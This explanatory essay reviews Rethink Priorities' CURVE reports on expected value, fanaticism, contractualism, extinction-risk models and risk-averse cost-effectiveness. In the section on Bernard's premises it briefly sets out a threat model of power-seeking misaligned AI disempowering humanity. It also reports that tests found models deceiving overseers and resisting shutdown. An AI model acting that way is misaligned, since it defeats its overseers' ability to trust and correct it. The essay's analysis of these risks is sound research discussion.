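# Rethink Priorities' CURVE sequence: modelling the value of reducing existential risk

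## What the sequence set out to test

CURVE ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation") is a set of ten reports on how donors should choose between global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential in some other way. Rethink Priorities published the reports in autumn 2023. It is a research organisation close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Most of the writers were on the organisation's Worldview Investigations Team, which was then only a few months old.

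The team examined two claims common among effective altruists: that we ought to set priorities by maximising expected value, and that anyone who does so will put existential risk ahead of every other cause. In the sequence's introduction, *Causes and uncertainty*, Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck doubt both. The first claim rests on one of several competing theories of rational choice. The second rests on estimates, many of them about the distant future, that can change greatly with small changes in assumptions. So a donor could accept expected value maximisation and still not fund work on existential risk. Fischer and Clatterbuck add that the sequence "does not defend a specific split" of resources between the three causes, for any donor or group.

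### Expected value and fanaticism

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Laura Duffy opens her report, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, with a choice between two buttons. Button A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people. Button B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of A is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and that of B is 0.01 × 1,200 = 12. Someone who maximises expected value therefore presses B, despite the 99% chance that it saves nobody.

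The rule appeals partly because it puts very different projects on one scale. CURVE's unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The researchers convert animal suffering into human-equivalent DALYs and score each project by the number of DALYs it averts per $1,000. The rule also has theoretical support from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose choices under uncertainty obey a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some measure of utility.

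The rule causes trouble when payoffs are very large, because a proportional rise in the payoff can offset any fall in the probability of success. Duffy's second version of button B offers 1.2 trillion lives at a probability of one in 100 billion. The product is still 12 lives, so the rule still ranks B above A, although B will now almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a near-certain large benefit.

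Rethink Priorities gives two examples that donors face. Insects and shrimps vastly outnumber people, so even a small probability that they can feel anything makes helping them worth more, in expectation, than helping humans. Future people could also vastly outnumber people alive today. If humanity might last another million years instead of a few centuries, a project with a slim chance of securing the longer future can have a higher expected value than one that reliably helps people now. In what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, the same reasoning gives you a good reason to hand your wallet to a stranger who claims magical powers and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow.

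A commenter on the introduction didn't take this as a reason to drop the rule, pointing out that a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small, only if value has no upper limit. Someone whose utility function levels off as total welfare grows can rank all certain outcomes exactly as a utilitarian would, obey the usual axioms and still decline the mugger's offer. Fischer replied that the team had focused on a cruder alternative, rounding very small probabilities down to zero, because that is probably what people do in practice.

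Refusing long shots also has awkward implications, however. A summary of *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* describes a choice between two rescues, when someone in a distant galaxy may or may not have tried to save other people. Neither rescue affects those people, yet the right choice for a "timid" agent, one who turns down long shots however large the prize, can depend on what happened in that galaxy. Fanaticism is therefore awkward for expected value maximisation, but it doesn't refute the rule unless the alternatives are less awkward.

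### Extinction, existential risk and the basis point

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. *Not all extinctions are equal* follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A totalitarian world order that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even though billions of people would still be alive. Fischer told readers that the CURVE reports largely focus on extinction and that the team tries to point this out along the way. The reports' results about extinction risk may not apply to a project that aims to prevent permanent tyranny.

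Reductions in risk are usually expressed in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. With roughly eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one basis point would save 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future people.

### The ten reports

The first part of the sequence considers alternatives to expected value maximisation from moral theory and several kinds of risk aversion. The second part retains expected value maximisation and examines whether it favours existential-risk work. Muñoz Morán (2023) builds a mathematical model of extinction risk in *How bad would human extinction be?*, and Bernard (2023) examines the "time of perils" in *Charting the precipice*. This is the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. The last part presents a tool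 for comparing causes and describes how Rethink Priorities makes its own decisions.

| Report | Author | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causes and uncertainty* | Fischer and Clatterbuck | Overview | Should donors maximise expected value, and does that favour existential-risk work? |
| *If Contractualism, Then AMF* | Fischer and an anonymous collaborator | Philosophical argument | Which cause wins if we must justify our choice to each person affected? |
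| *The Risks and Rewards of Prioritizing Animals of Uncertain Sentience* | Clatterbuck | Formal theories of risk aversion | Should we help vast numbers of animals that may feel nothing? |
| *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* | Duffy | Simulation | How do attitudes to risk reorder the causes? |
| *Is x-risk the most cost-effective…?* | Duffy | Simple cost-effectiveness model | Does existential-risk work win without the far future? |
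| *Charting the precipice* | Bernard | Analysis of premises | What must be true for the time of perils to support existential-risk work? |
| *How bad would human extinction be?* | Muñoz Morán | Mathematical model | When is reducing extinction risk astronomically valuable? |
| *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* | Bernard | Statistics on field trials | How fast do forecasts lose their worth? |
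| *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* | Several authors | Online tool | How do projects compare under a user's own assumptions? |
| *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* | The co-CEOs | Statement of practice | How should the organisation itself decide? |

### The contractualist case for malaria nets

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* departs most radically from expected value. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bednets. Contractualism is a moral theory whose standard version comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to Suikkanen's *Contractualism*, the theory holds that an action is right when it is authorised by the moral principles that no one could reasonably reject. Most moral theorists agree that wrong acts are hard to justify to others, but Scanlon reverses the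 usual explanation and holds that the acts are wrong because we cannot justify them.

The theory's key restriction is that each person may object only on his or her own behalf, so five people cannot pool five small complaints into a large one. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is caught on live wires in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Freeing him from very painful shocks would cut off the broadcast for ten minutes. However many millions are watching, no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering, so you ought to free him.

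Fischer and his co-author move from the Jones case to philanthropy in three steps. They first generalise the verdict: given contractualism, preventing a few grave and certain harms takes priority over preventing any number of trivial ones. They think numbers can still matter in other cases. If you could either save Nora's life or save other people from permanent paraplegia, they think you should help the others if there are enough of them. But you should save Nora rather than prevent any number of papercuts.

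The second step extends this from harms to chances of harm by assuming the "ex ante" version of contractualism. On this version, the strength of your claim to my help depends on how much my help would improve your prospects, judged before anyone knows how things will turn out. Scanlon himself rejects it, but one attraction is that it can justify to everyone a vaccination programme that will almost certainly injure a few people, if the programme is in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose that Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people have a 1% chance each, and you can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. An expected-value maximiser helps the 200, because that saves two lives in expectation rather than half a life. The ex ante contractualist probably helps Amy, because her claim is fifty times as strong as any of theirs.

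Donating to AMF gives each person in a limited pool a noticeable reduction in the chance of death. Work on extinction risk gives everyone alive a much smaller reduction, which the authors assume is typically a basis point. Future people have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them will almost certainly never exist. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in a lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so a given couple could in principle conceive any of roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ different children. Contractualists do not add these tiny claims together, so the size of the future, which drives the expected-value argument, does not affect their comparison. The authors propose that a contractualist donor should maximise something like the moral claims met per dollar, each weighted by its strength, rather than welfare gained per dollar.

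The paper tests its conclusion against two rival priorities, correcting injustices and preventing fates worse than death. Contractualists care about fairness, but that doesn't mean they must put injustices first. If Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger from an agonising death, he should save the stranger. Fates worse than death are harder to dismiss, because cutting someone's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.0002 to 0.0001 could ground a stronger claim than cutting someone else's chance of dying from 0.2 to 0.1. The paper answers that the relevant scenarios, such as torture by a malicious AI, are probably too unlikely to count.

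They also concede that work on AI risk would win if the danger to people now alive were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough. According to one commenter, malaria typically kills fewer than 0.3% of people a year where AMF works, and a net lasts about two years, which caps the average benefit at around 0.6%. That is sixty times the benefit of a project that cuts extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, close to Amy's ratio of fifty. But a programme that could cut the risk by a whole percentage point would do more good than the nets. Fischer agreed that "these are exactly the probabilities that matter" and said that he was pessimistic about anyone's ability to reduce AI risk. The conclusion in favour of malaria nets therefore depends on an empirical guess about how much that risk can be reduced, as well as on a moral theory.

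### One certain life or many probable ones

In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Jack Malde (2023) objects that contractualism can favour spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over spending the same sum to save, almost certainly, far more. He calls this "almost antithetical to the core ideas of Effective Altruism". The objection began in a comment on *If contractualism, then AMF*, where a reader imagined a woman, Mary, who will die without a billion-dollar cure. Three dollars from each of 330 million Americans would pay for it, and losing three dollars is far less serious for any of them than dying is for Mary. The same money could buy bednets for hundreds of millions of people, at roughly three dollars each. But each net averts only a small chance of death, so a contractualist seems bound to cure Mary instead.

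A second commenter made the point with a sharper example, in which you can shoot down only one of two missiles. One will kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The other will kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities, though nobody knows which 1,000. An ex ante contractualist would save Bob, because he is certain to die if his missile isn't stopped, while each city-dweller faces only a tiny risk. The commenter knew of no defender of the view who accepts this conclusion, and thought the example was close to a decisive argument against the view.

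In one of several replies, Fischer endorsed another reader's suggestion that chances of death, however small, might count as relevant to one another and so add up. This would let the nets outweigh Mary, but it damages the original argument. If small chances of death add up, the 200 people outweigh Amy, and the eight billion beneficiaries of work to prevent extinction count again. A cut-off based on relative strength doesn't obviously help. A net's 0.6% is about a 170th of Mary's claim, while a basis point (0.01%) is a 60th of the net's, so any such cut-off that lets the nets count against Mary also lets the basis point count against the nets.

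His other answers are stronger. One is that people have weaker claims to very expensive help than to cheap help, which counts against spending a billion on Mary. Another is that a donor can limit contractualism to the options that philanthropists take seriously, which do not include Mary's cure. He partly conceded the missile objection, calling the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker", because he thinks every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere and prefers to look for actions that several theories support. He also noted that the philosopher Emma Curran had reached the same practical conclusion from the "ex post" version of contractualism, which judges claims by how things actually turn out.

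Fischer said he was mainly defending the "if" in his title, not contractualism itself. He argued that anyone who gives contractualism some credence should doubt that all resources should go to existential risk. Even this modest conclusion doesn't follow under Malde's method for handling moral uncertainty, which multiplies the value each theory assigns to an action by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds up the results. Malde gives most weight to expected value maximisation, so if existential-risk work had astronomical value under that theory, this would outweigh any contractualist objection. His method is itself a form of expected value maximisation, applied to theories instead of outcomes, so a donor who dislikes fanaticism may dislike it here too. For anyone who reasons as Malde does, though, the decision depends on the second of CURVE's two claims, and on whether preventing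 extinction is worth that much.

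## A mathematical model of extinction risk and the premises behind it

People who argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value often multiply a small reduction in risk by the value of an enormous future. This overlooks later catastrophes that could cut that future short. The philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski built a simple model that accounts for them, and Thorstad (2022) extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

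### Why higher risk does not make mitigation more valuable

The model divides the future into equal periods, usually centuries. Each period that humanity survives has the same value v, each brings the same probability r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives the first period with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

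V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

If an action cuts this century's extinction risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival yields this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. So the action is worth fr × v/r = fv.

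The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it shortens the future that survivors can expect in the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth just one century of human life.

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) shows that if f is a fixed amount subtracted from the risk, the reduction is worth fv/r, which falls as the risk r rises. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much at 0.2% risk as at 20%. Using a fixed amount addresses the concern that comparing equal fractions may seem unfair, since taking ten points off a 20% risk is probably harder than taking one point off a 2% risk.

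Reducing risk is worth more if the value of each century grows over time, though mostly when risk is low. If the Nth century is worth N² times the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at 20% risk per century, and 49,950 times as much at 0.2%. Lasting reductions in risk are worth less than one might expect. With constant value and 20% risk, cutting the risk of every future century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

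Thorstad concludes that a pessimist's best hope is the time of perils. If the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then drops, the value of the same one-century cut becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S,

where S is the value of the safe future. The first term can never exceed fv, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. With 20% risk during the perils and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.4 if they last twenty. The perils must be short and the later risk very low.

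### Twenty possible futures

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the full version of his CURVE report, replaces centuries with years and lets both risk and value change from one year to the next. Writing rₜ for the risk in year t and vₜ for the value of that year if humanity survives it, the expected value of a world w is

E(w) = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

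The value of an action is this sum with the action minus the sum without it. He keeps the assumption that extinction ends all value, and measures reductions in risk as fractions.

He models four paths for risk. It can stay constant, follow the time of perils, decay exponentially towards a low floor, or pass through two "great filters", periods of unusually high risk each followed by a calmer era. The time of perils is the special case with a single filter. If AI is the first filter, the second might be a dying sun or hostile aliens.

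Value either stays constant, grows linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling. Cubic growth is a common way to model expansion through space. Muñoz Morán rescales the growth from centuries to years, so under cubic growth a year of human life is worth eight times today's value after one century and a thousand times after nine.

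The remaining variable is persistence, the number of years the action keeps risk lower than it would otherwise have been. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

In his worked example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century, then 0.01% a year, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. The first rate gives a one-in-five chance of extinction over the century, which the report misprints as a one-in-five chance of surviving. Without action, the future is worth about 5,116.5 years of present-day value. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the chance of surviving them from about 98.9% to 99.4%, which raises the value of the future to about 5,145.2 years, a gain of about 28.6 years.

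Nearly all of that gain comes from the safe era. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% for ever, the same action would be worth about 2.5 years, which is what the simple model gives for halving the risk in each of five years.

Halving the risk is extremely optimistic, so Muñoz Morán also takes a more realistic case, f = 0.0001, which he calls one basis point. This cut is relative, removing one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. If the risk is 0.2229% a year, a five-year cut of this size lowers the chance of extinction by roughly one in 900,000, or about a ninetieth of a basis point in the usual sense. The table gives the value of such a cut in years of present-day value.

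| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The highest figure is about 110 million times the lowest. Starting from constant risk and value, switching to the time of perils multiplies the result by 18, and switching to cubic growth multiplies it by almost 700. Making both changes multiplies it by far more than the product of these factors, because rapid growth adds much value only if people survive long enough to benefit from it. Logistic growth is an exception, since value can approach its ceiling within the few centuries that humanity can expect to survive even at constant risk.

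One year of present-day value represents roughly eight billion people each living a year at 85% of full health, so even the lowest figure, 0.0005 of that value, is about 3.4 million healthy years of life. The model leaves out the cost of reducing the risk, so it can't show whether doing so is cost-effective.

Several comparisons in the report's text don't match its table. The text says that value under cubic growth is 11 million times constant value in the time of perils scenario, but the table's ratio is about 6 million. The text also gives two billion years as the upper end of the range for plausible persistence. The table gives about 546,000 for a risk reduction lasting 50 years, and only about two million under the time of perils for one lasting 2,000 years. The forum copy that Rethink Priorities still had online in December 2025 repeats both errors and the misprint about surviving the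 century.

### How long an effect has to last

A reduction in risk is worth more the longer it lasts, but with diminishing returns. Under constant risk and value, extending the reduction from five years to 50 raises its value from 0.0005 to 0.0047 years, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value only from 0.030 to 0.044 years. Returns diminish because humanity may well be extinct before the later years of protection arrive. In the time of perils scenario, they also diminish because little risk is left to reduce once the danger has passed.

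Muñoz Morán doubts that reductions in risk will persist for more than 50 years in practice. Politics and technology change, and actions that reduce risk both greatly and for a long time are rare. Another group might also have taken the same action a little later. If an action protects the world for ten years but another group would have taken it in year five, it isn't obvious that the first group deserves credit for all ten.

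He offers this as a hypothesis, without data on how long the effects of real interventions last. Accepting it would still allow for very valuable interventions. Extending a cut in risk from five years to 50 multiplies its value by about ten in most scenarios, and a five-year cut already has enormous value if humanity is about to reach safety and then grow. In that case, humanity has to keep surviving, but the action's effect on risk can fade quickly.

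### Finite values and tiny credences

All 20 scenarios give a finite value, even in a universe that never ends. Muñoz Morán proves this using the ratio of each term in the sum to the one before it, (vₜ₊₁/vₜ)(1 − rₜ₊₁). Under linear, quadratic or cubic growth, value rises by an ever smaller proportion each year, so vₜ₊₁/vₜ approaches 1. The same happens when logistic growth levels off. If risk never falls below some positive floor, the full ratio eventually stays below a fixed number less than 1, which makes the sum finite.

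The proof fails if value grows exponentially forever and outpaces the risk, as with growth of 1% a year and a constant risk of 0.2% a year. It also fails if risk decays exponentially to zero, because humanity then has a nonzero chance of surviving forever and the sum grows without limit.

The results depend heavily on the floor. A commenter on the forum noted that a yearly risk of 0.01% implies about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of surviving a million years, and argued that this comes close to assuming that "long-lived technologically advanced civilization is impossible". Muñoz Morán replied that the same rate implies a 99% chance of surviving each century. He acknowledged that a much lower floor might be more realistic, and said he had no strong intuitions either way.

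Another reader cited the researcher Carl Shulman's guess that the long-run risk is one in a million per century, roughly 10,000 times lower than the model's floor. That would make the safe era about 10,000 times as valuable if value stayed constant. If value grew cubically, the era's total value would vary with the inverse fourth power of the risk, so it would be about 10¹⁶ times as valuable, provided that growth could continue for so long.

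Uncertainty about the risk floor can make the expected value infinite again. One comment suggests starting with the assumption that every constant risk per century, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), so the expected number of centuries survived is ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. Humanity's expected lifespan is finite for any particular risk above zero, but the average over all of them is infinite. Treating very low risks as unlikely is therefore not enough to keep the value finite.

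Muñoz Morán infers from his finite totals that assigning "any minuscule credence" to one scenario will not let it overshadow the rest. His own figures contradict this. If you are almost certain of constant risk and constant value, but give a one-in-a-million chance to the time of perils with cubic growth, the unlikely scenario contributes 0.0546 years, about 110 times as much as the likely one. It would contribute less only if you gave it a chance below about one in 110 million.

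With finite values, no scenario can dominate at every credence above zero. The result also depends on which other scenarios you take seriously. A one-in-a-thousand chance of logistic growth under constant risk contributes 0.18 years, more than three times as much as the long shot. Still, a donor who maximises expected value can't dismiss the time of perils merely by calling it improbable, because its contribution depends on how improbable it is.

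### Eighteen premises

Pessimists also can't simply assume that the perils will end. They usually think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and later technology will presumably be more powerful. Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting risk to fall anyway. One comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that technology, rather than consumption, drives the largest risks, and that safety research can create risks of its own, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it.

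He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the perils. Bernard examines this view, which is popular among people who work on existential risk. On this view, the greatest present danger is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If humanity builds aligned AI instead, that AI will protect it from all other dangers. Bernard divides the argument into four claims and 18 premises.

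| Main claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Risk is high now and we can reduce it | Capable AI agents become feasible; there are strong incentives to deploy them; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI seeks power; some of it permanently disempowers humanity; other risks are real but don't destroy us first |
| Aligned AI makes the risk very low for good | It can solve other existential risks; it stops misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; bad actors never control it; no unknown risks await |
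| The future is long, large and good | Aligned AI creates a great deal of value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and fare tolerably; we meet no aliens |
| Morality gives that future great weight | Value adds up across lives; future lives count almost as much as present ones |

The third claim covers a possibility that Muñoz Morán's model leaves out by giving every year of survival a positive value. Survival could be worse than extinction if humanity spread factory farming to other planets or created vast numbers of unhappy digital minds. Bernard said in the comments that he was surprised how rarely people distinguish an empty universe from one full of suffering.

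Some of the premises about AI are easier to accept than others. Systems that can plan are useful for many tasks, so the incentives to deploy them should be strong, though Bernard notes that governments could restrict them or reserve them for their own use.

In 2023 Bernard saw little empirical evidence that public models seek power. Tests have since found models deceiving their overseers and resisting shutdown. These results make harmful misaligned behaviour much more plausible, but the behaviour observed falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

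Solving the other risks would take more than a capable, aligned AI, because some risks on Bernard's list, such as war between great powers, are as much political as technical. AI could also make these risks worse by speeding up arms races.

Keeping an AI aligned indefinitely is also hard. Bad actors must never corrupt it, and its goals must not drift away from humanity's as new versions replace old ones.

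### How the premises combine

If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 0.00038% chance of holding. At 75% each, the chance is 0.56%. At 25% each, it is about 1.5 in 100 billion (Bernard prints a percentage 100 times too high). Each premise would need a probability of about 96% for the argument to have a 50% chance of holding.

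Bernard offers these numbers only as an illustration and warns of the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone makes a conclusion look absurdly unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities.

The argument does not need all of the premises. Bernard agreed with one commenter that it still works if AI is the only serious risk, and told another that only the four main claims are needed. The future could be vast even without happy digital minds, though they would make it larger. Some moral theories that reject simply adding up welfare also support reducing existential risk. Something other than AI, such as settlements in space, might end the perils.

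The premises aren't independent either. Bernard notes that an AI powerful enough to prevent engineered pandemics is more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival, so one premise raises the probability of the other. Some premises probably make others less likely. If alignment is very hard to achieve, for example, it may also be hard to maintain indefinitely. If the 18 premises amounted to four independent claims at 50% each, their joint probability would be about 6%, over 16,000 times the figure for 18 independent premises at 50% each. The number of premises is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

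Bernard's doubts about particular premises are stronger evidence. He feels least sure of the second claim, especially the idea that AI could drastically reduce the other risks and would remain aligned almost forever. He thinks the least plausible premise is that there are no unknown risks to come.

Whether a low joint probability matters depends on the payoff. If value stays constant, a five-year cut in risk is only 18 times as valuable under the time of perils as under constant risk, so a joint probability of 0.00038% makes no practical difference. With cubic growth, the same probability contributes about 0.2 years, more than 400 times the lowest figure in Muñoz Morán's table. If each premise has a probability of 25%, the contribution drops to about a 600th of that figure. The contribution equals the figure when each premise has a probability of about 36%, and few people could say with confidence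 whether their own estimates are above or below that.

Bernard accepts that even a 10% chance that the full argument is right could be enough for someone who maximises expected value. But he argues that a donor relying on this version alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%, and perhaps on one so small that acting on it would count as fanaticism.

### Lock-in and the case for other goals

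Malde thinks these results count against preventing extinction more than against work on existential risk in general. Extinction is permanent, but a humanity that survives this decade can still die out in the next. He suggests looking for events that lock in one of several lasting futures, some better than others. Steering the world towards a better one could have effects that do not fade. Nobody else could do the same thing later, because there would be only one chance.

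One of his examples is artificial general intelligence, which might give its first developers enough power to set the world's values permanently. It would then matter a great deal whether a democracy or a totalitarian state developed it first. Another is the creation of sentient machines, which might multiply quickly, keep the level of welfare they began with, and outlive humanity. Persuading people beforehand that such machines matter morally could improve an immense number of lives.

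Malde grants that locking in good values achieves little if humanity soon goes extinct anyway. His machines avoid this problem only if they outlive us. His proposal also needs premises much like Bernard's, namely that lock-in is possible, that it will last, and that people today can predict which actions will help. If the time of perils hypothesis is true, survival becomes close to a lasting state, and preventing extinction has the lasting effect that Malde says it lacks.

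Later writers disagree about whether this strengthens or weakens the case for focusing on reducing such risks. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for someone who cares mainly about the far future. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that it is extremely hard to do anything now that predictably affects the world trillions of years from now, and that this is a reason to concentrate on extinction, whose effects clearly last.

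In a March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt said that most of the existential risk from AI, in expectation, does not involve human extinction (*Discussion Thread*, 2025). He said that even where humans do die out, an intelligence that originated on Earth may often survive and keep acting in the universe. Muñoz Morán's model cannot represent that outcome, whether what the successors build is good or bad, because its equations assign no value to anything after extinction.

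## Simulations of cost-effectiveness under different attitudes to risk

Muñoz Morán and Bernard ask how much a donor who maximises expected value should care about extinction risk. Laura Duffy's two reports also consider donors with other attitudes to risk. She estimates the cost-effectiveness of several projects by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values for the uncertain inputs and computing the outcome each time. She then ranks the projects under several theories of choice. Her second report leaves out everyone who will live after the next few generations, so its results don't depend on the time of perils.

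### Three attitudes to risk

The distinctions come from Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*. A donor who wants to avoid the worst gives extra weight to the worst states the world could be in, whoever causes them. A donor with difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that her own action does nothing or does harm. A donor with ambiguity aversion prefers options with well-known probabilities to those whose probabilities are guesses.

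Clatterbuck illustrates ambiguity with a coin. Matt has seen it land heads in about half of 1,000 flips, while Pat knows nothing about it. Both put the chance of heads at 50%, so a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails has an expected value of $2.50 for either of them. If Pat is averse to ambiguity, she may still prefer a guaranteed $1 to the bet.

For the other two attitudes, Clatterbuck uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU). Rank the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or better. Then

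REU = x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)(x₃ − x₂) + … + r(pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

You are sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so you start there and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person uses a function that shrinks probabilities, such as r(p) = p², Buchak's working example.

Squaring the probabilities reverses Duffy's choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The first option is worth 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8 and the second 0.01² × 1,200 = 0.12.

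The formula's recommendation depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose you can either raise the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 to 0 or raise that of 1,000 people from 10 to 50, and that shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient. Helping the shrimp adds 100,000 units in expectation, and helping the people adds 40,000. If outcomes are states of the whole world, squaring the probabilities increases the shrimp's advantage, to 190,000 against 40,000, because it gives extra weight to the worst state, in which vast numbers of shrimp suffer. If outcomes are the differences you make, the shrimp's figure falls to 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the formula recommends helping the people.

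The reversal depends on the 10%. At any probability of sentience above 20%, the difference-making donor also helps the shrimp, and Rethink Priorities' own average estimate is about 40%. Chickens do well on every version. Raising a million of them from −1 to 1, with a 90% chance that they are sentient, is worth 0.9² × 2,000,000 = 1.62 million to the difference-making donor. (Clatterbuck's table gives half that, which is still 20 times the figure for people.)

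Duffy also uses weighted-linear utility (WLU), a theory that Bottomley and Williamson published in 2023. It bases the extra weight on how bad an outcome is, rather than on its rank:

WLU = Σ qᵢ w(xᵢ) xᵢ ÷ Σ qᵢ w(xᵢ),

where qᵢ is the probability of exactly xᵢ and w is a weight that rises as outcomes get worse. Under this theory, a disaster counts for more than its probability, and a larger disaster for more still.

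Each theory gives up a plausible principle. Davis and Wildeford (2023) point out in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* that Buchak's theory violates "betweenness", the principle that a lottery over two options should rank somewhere between them. Weighted-linear utility violates "homotheticity", the principle that mixing the same chance of the worst outcome into two options shouldn't change their order. Neither theory rules out fanaticism in principle. Even with squared probabilities, a one-in-100-billion chance beats the safe button if the prize is more than about 10²³ lives.

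### How a good bet becomes a bad one

A project might have a two-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a billion deaths. Its expected value is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 lives. Under Buchak's formula with squaring, the success gets a weight of (2 × 10⁻⁶)² = 4 × 10⁻¹², so it contributes 0.004 lives. The harm's weight is one minus the square of the chance of avoiding it, 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)², which is about two in a million. The total is therefore about −2,000 lives.

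The theory gives almost no weight to the rare success and doubles the weight of the rare harm. If the project couldn't backfire, its value would shrink towards zero but never turn negative, so long shots have negative value under this theory only if they might make things worse.

Squaring is quite a strong form of risk aversion. Under it, you would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 10% chance of saving 1,000, whereas someone who maximises expected value needs only a 1% chance. Duffy's "moderate" level corresponds to a 5% chance, which makes the exponent about 1.54 if r is a power of p. A one-in-a-million chance of success is then weighted at about 1/1,700 of its probability, and a one-in-a-million chance of harm at about 1.5 times its probability.

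Duffy chose the 5% level based on her own intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents would take the gamble only if the chance was above 5%. This is weak evidence for such an important parameter. The poll also asked about chances of a few per cent, so the results depend on extrapolating people's attitudes to the far smaller chance that any one project averts extinction.

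### How nine projects rank

For Rethink Priorities, Duffy compared nine projects. Two were in global health: the Against Malaria Foundation and a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success. Three would help animals: corporate campaigns to free hens from cages, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds. The other four were existential-risk projects, classed as either "risky" or "conservative". Risky projects have a larger expected effect than conservative ones, but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Each type has a near-term version, whose effects last 100 to 1,000 years, and a long-term version, whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

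To compare species, Duffy multiplied the probability that an animal is sentient by its welfare range (how much better or worse off it can be, as a fraction of the human range). She gave hens an average welfare range of 0.29 and a 90% chance of sentience, and shrimp an average of 0.44 and a 40% chance. The welfare range for shrimp is extremely uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 2.

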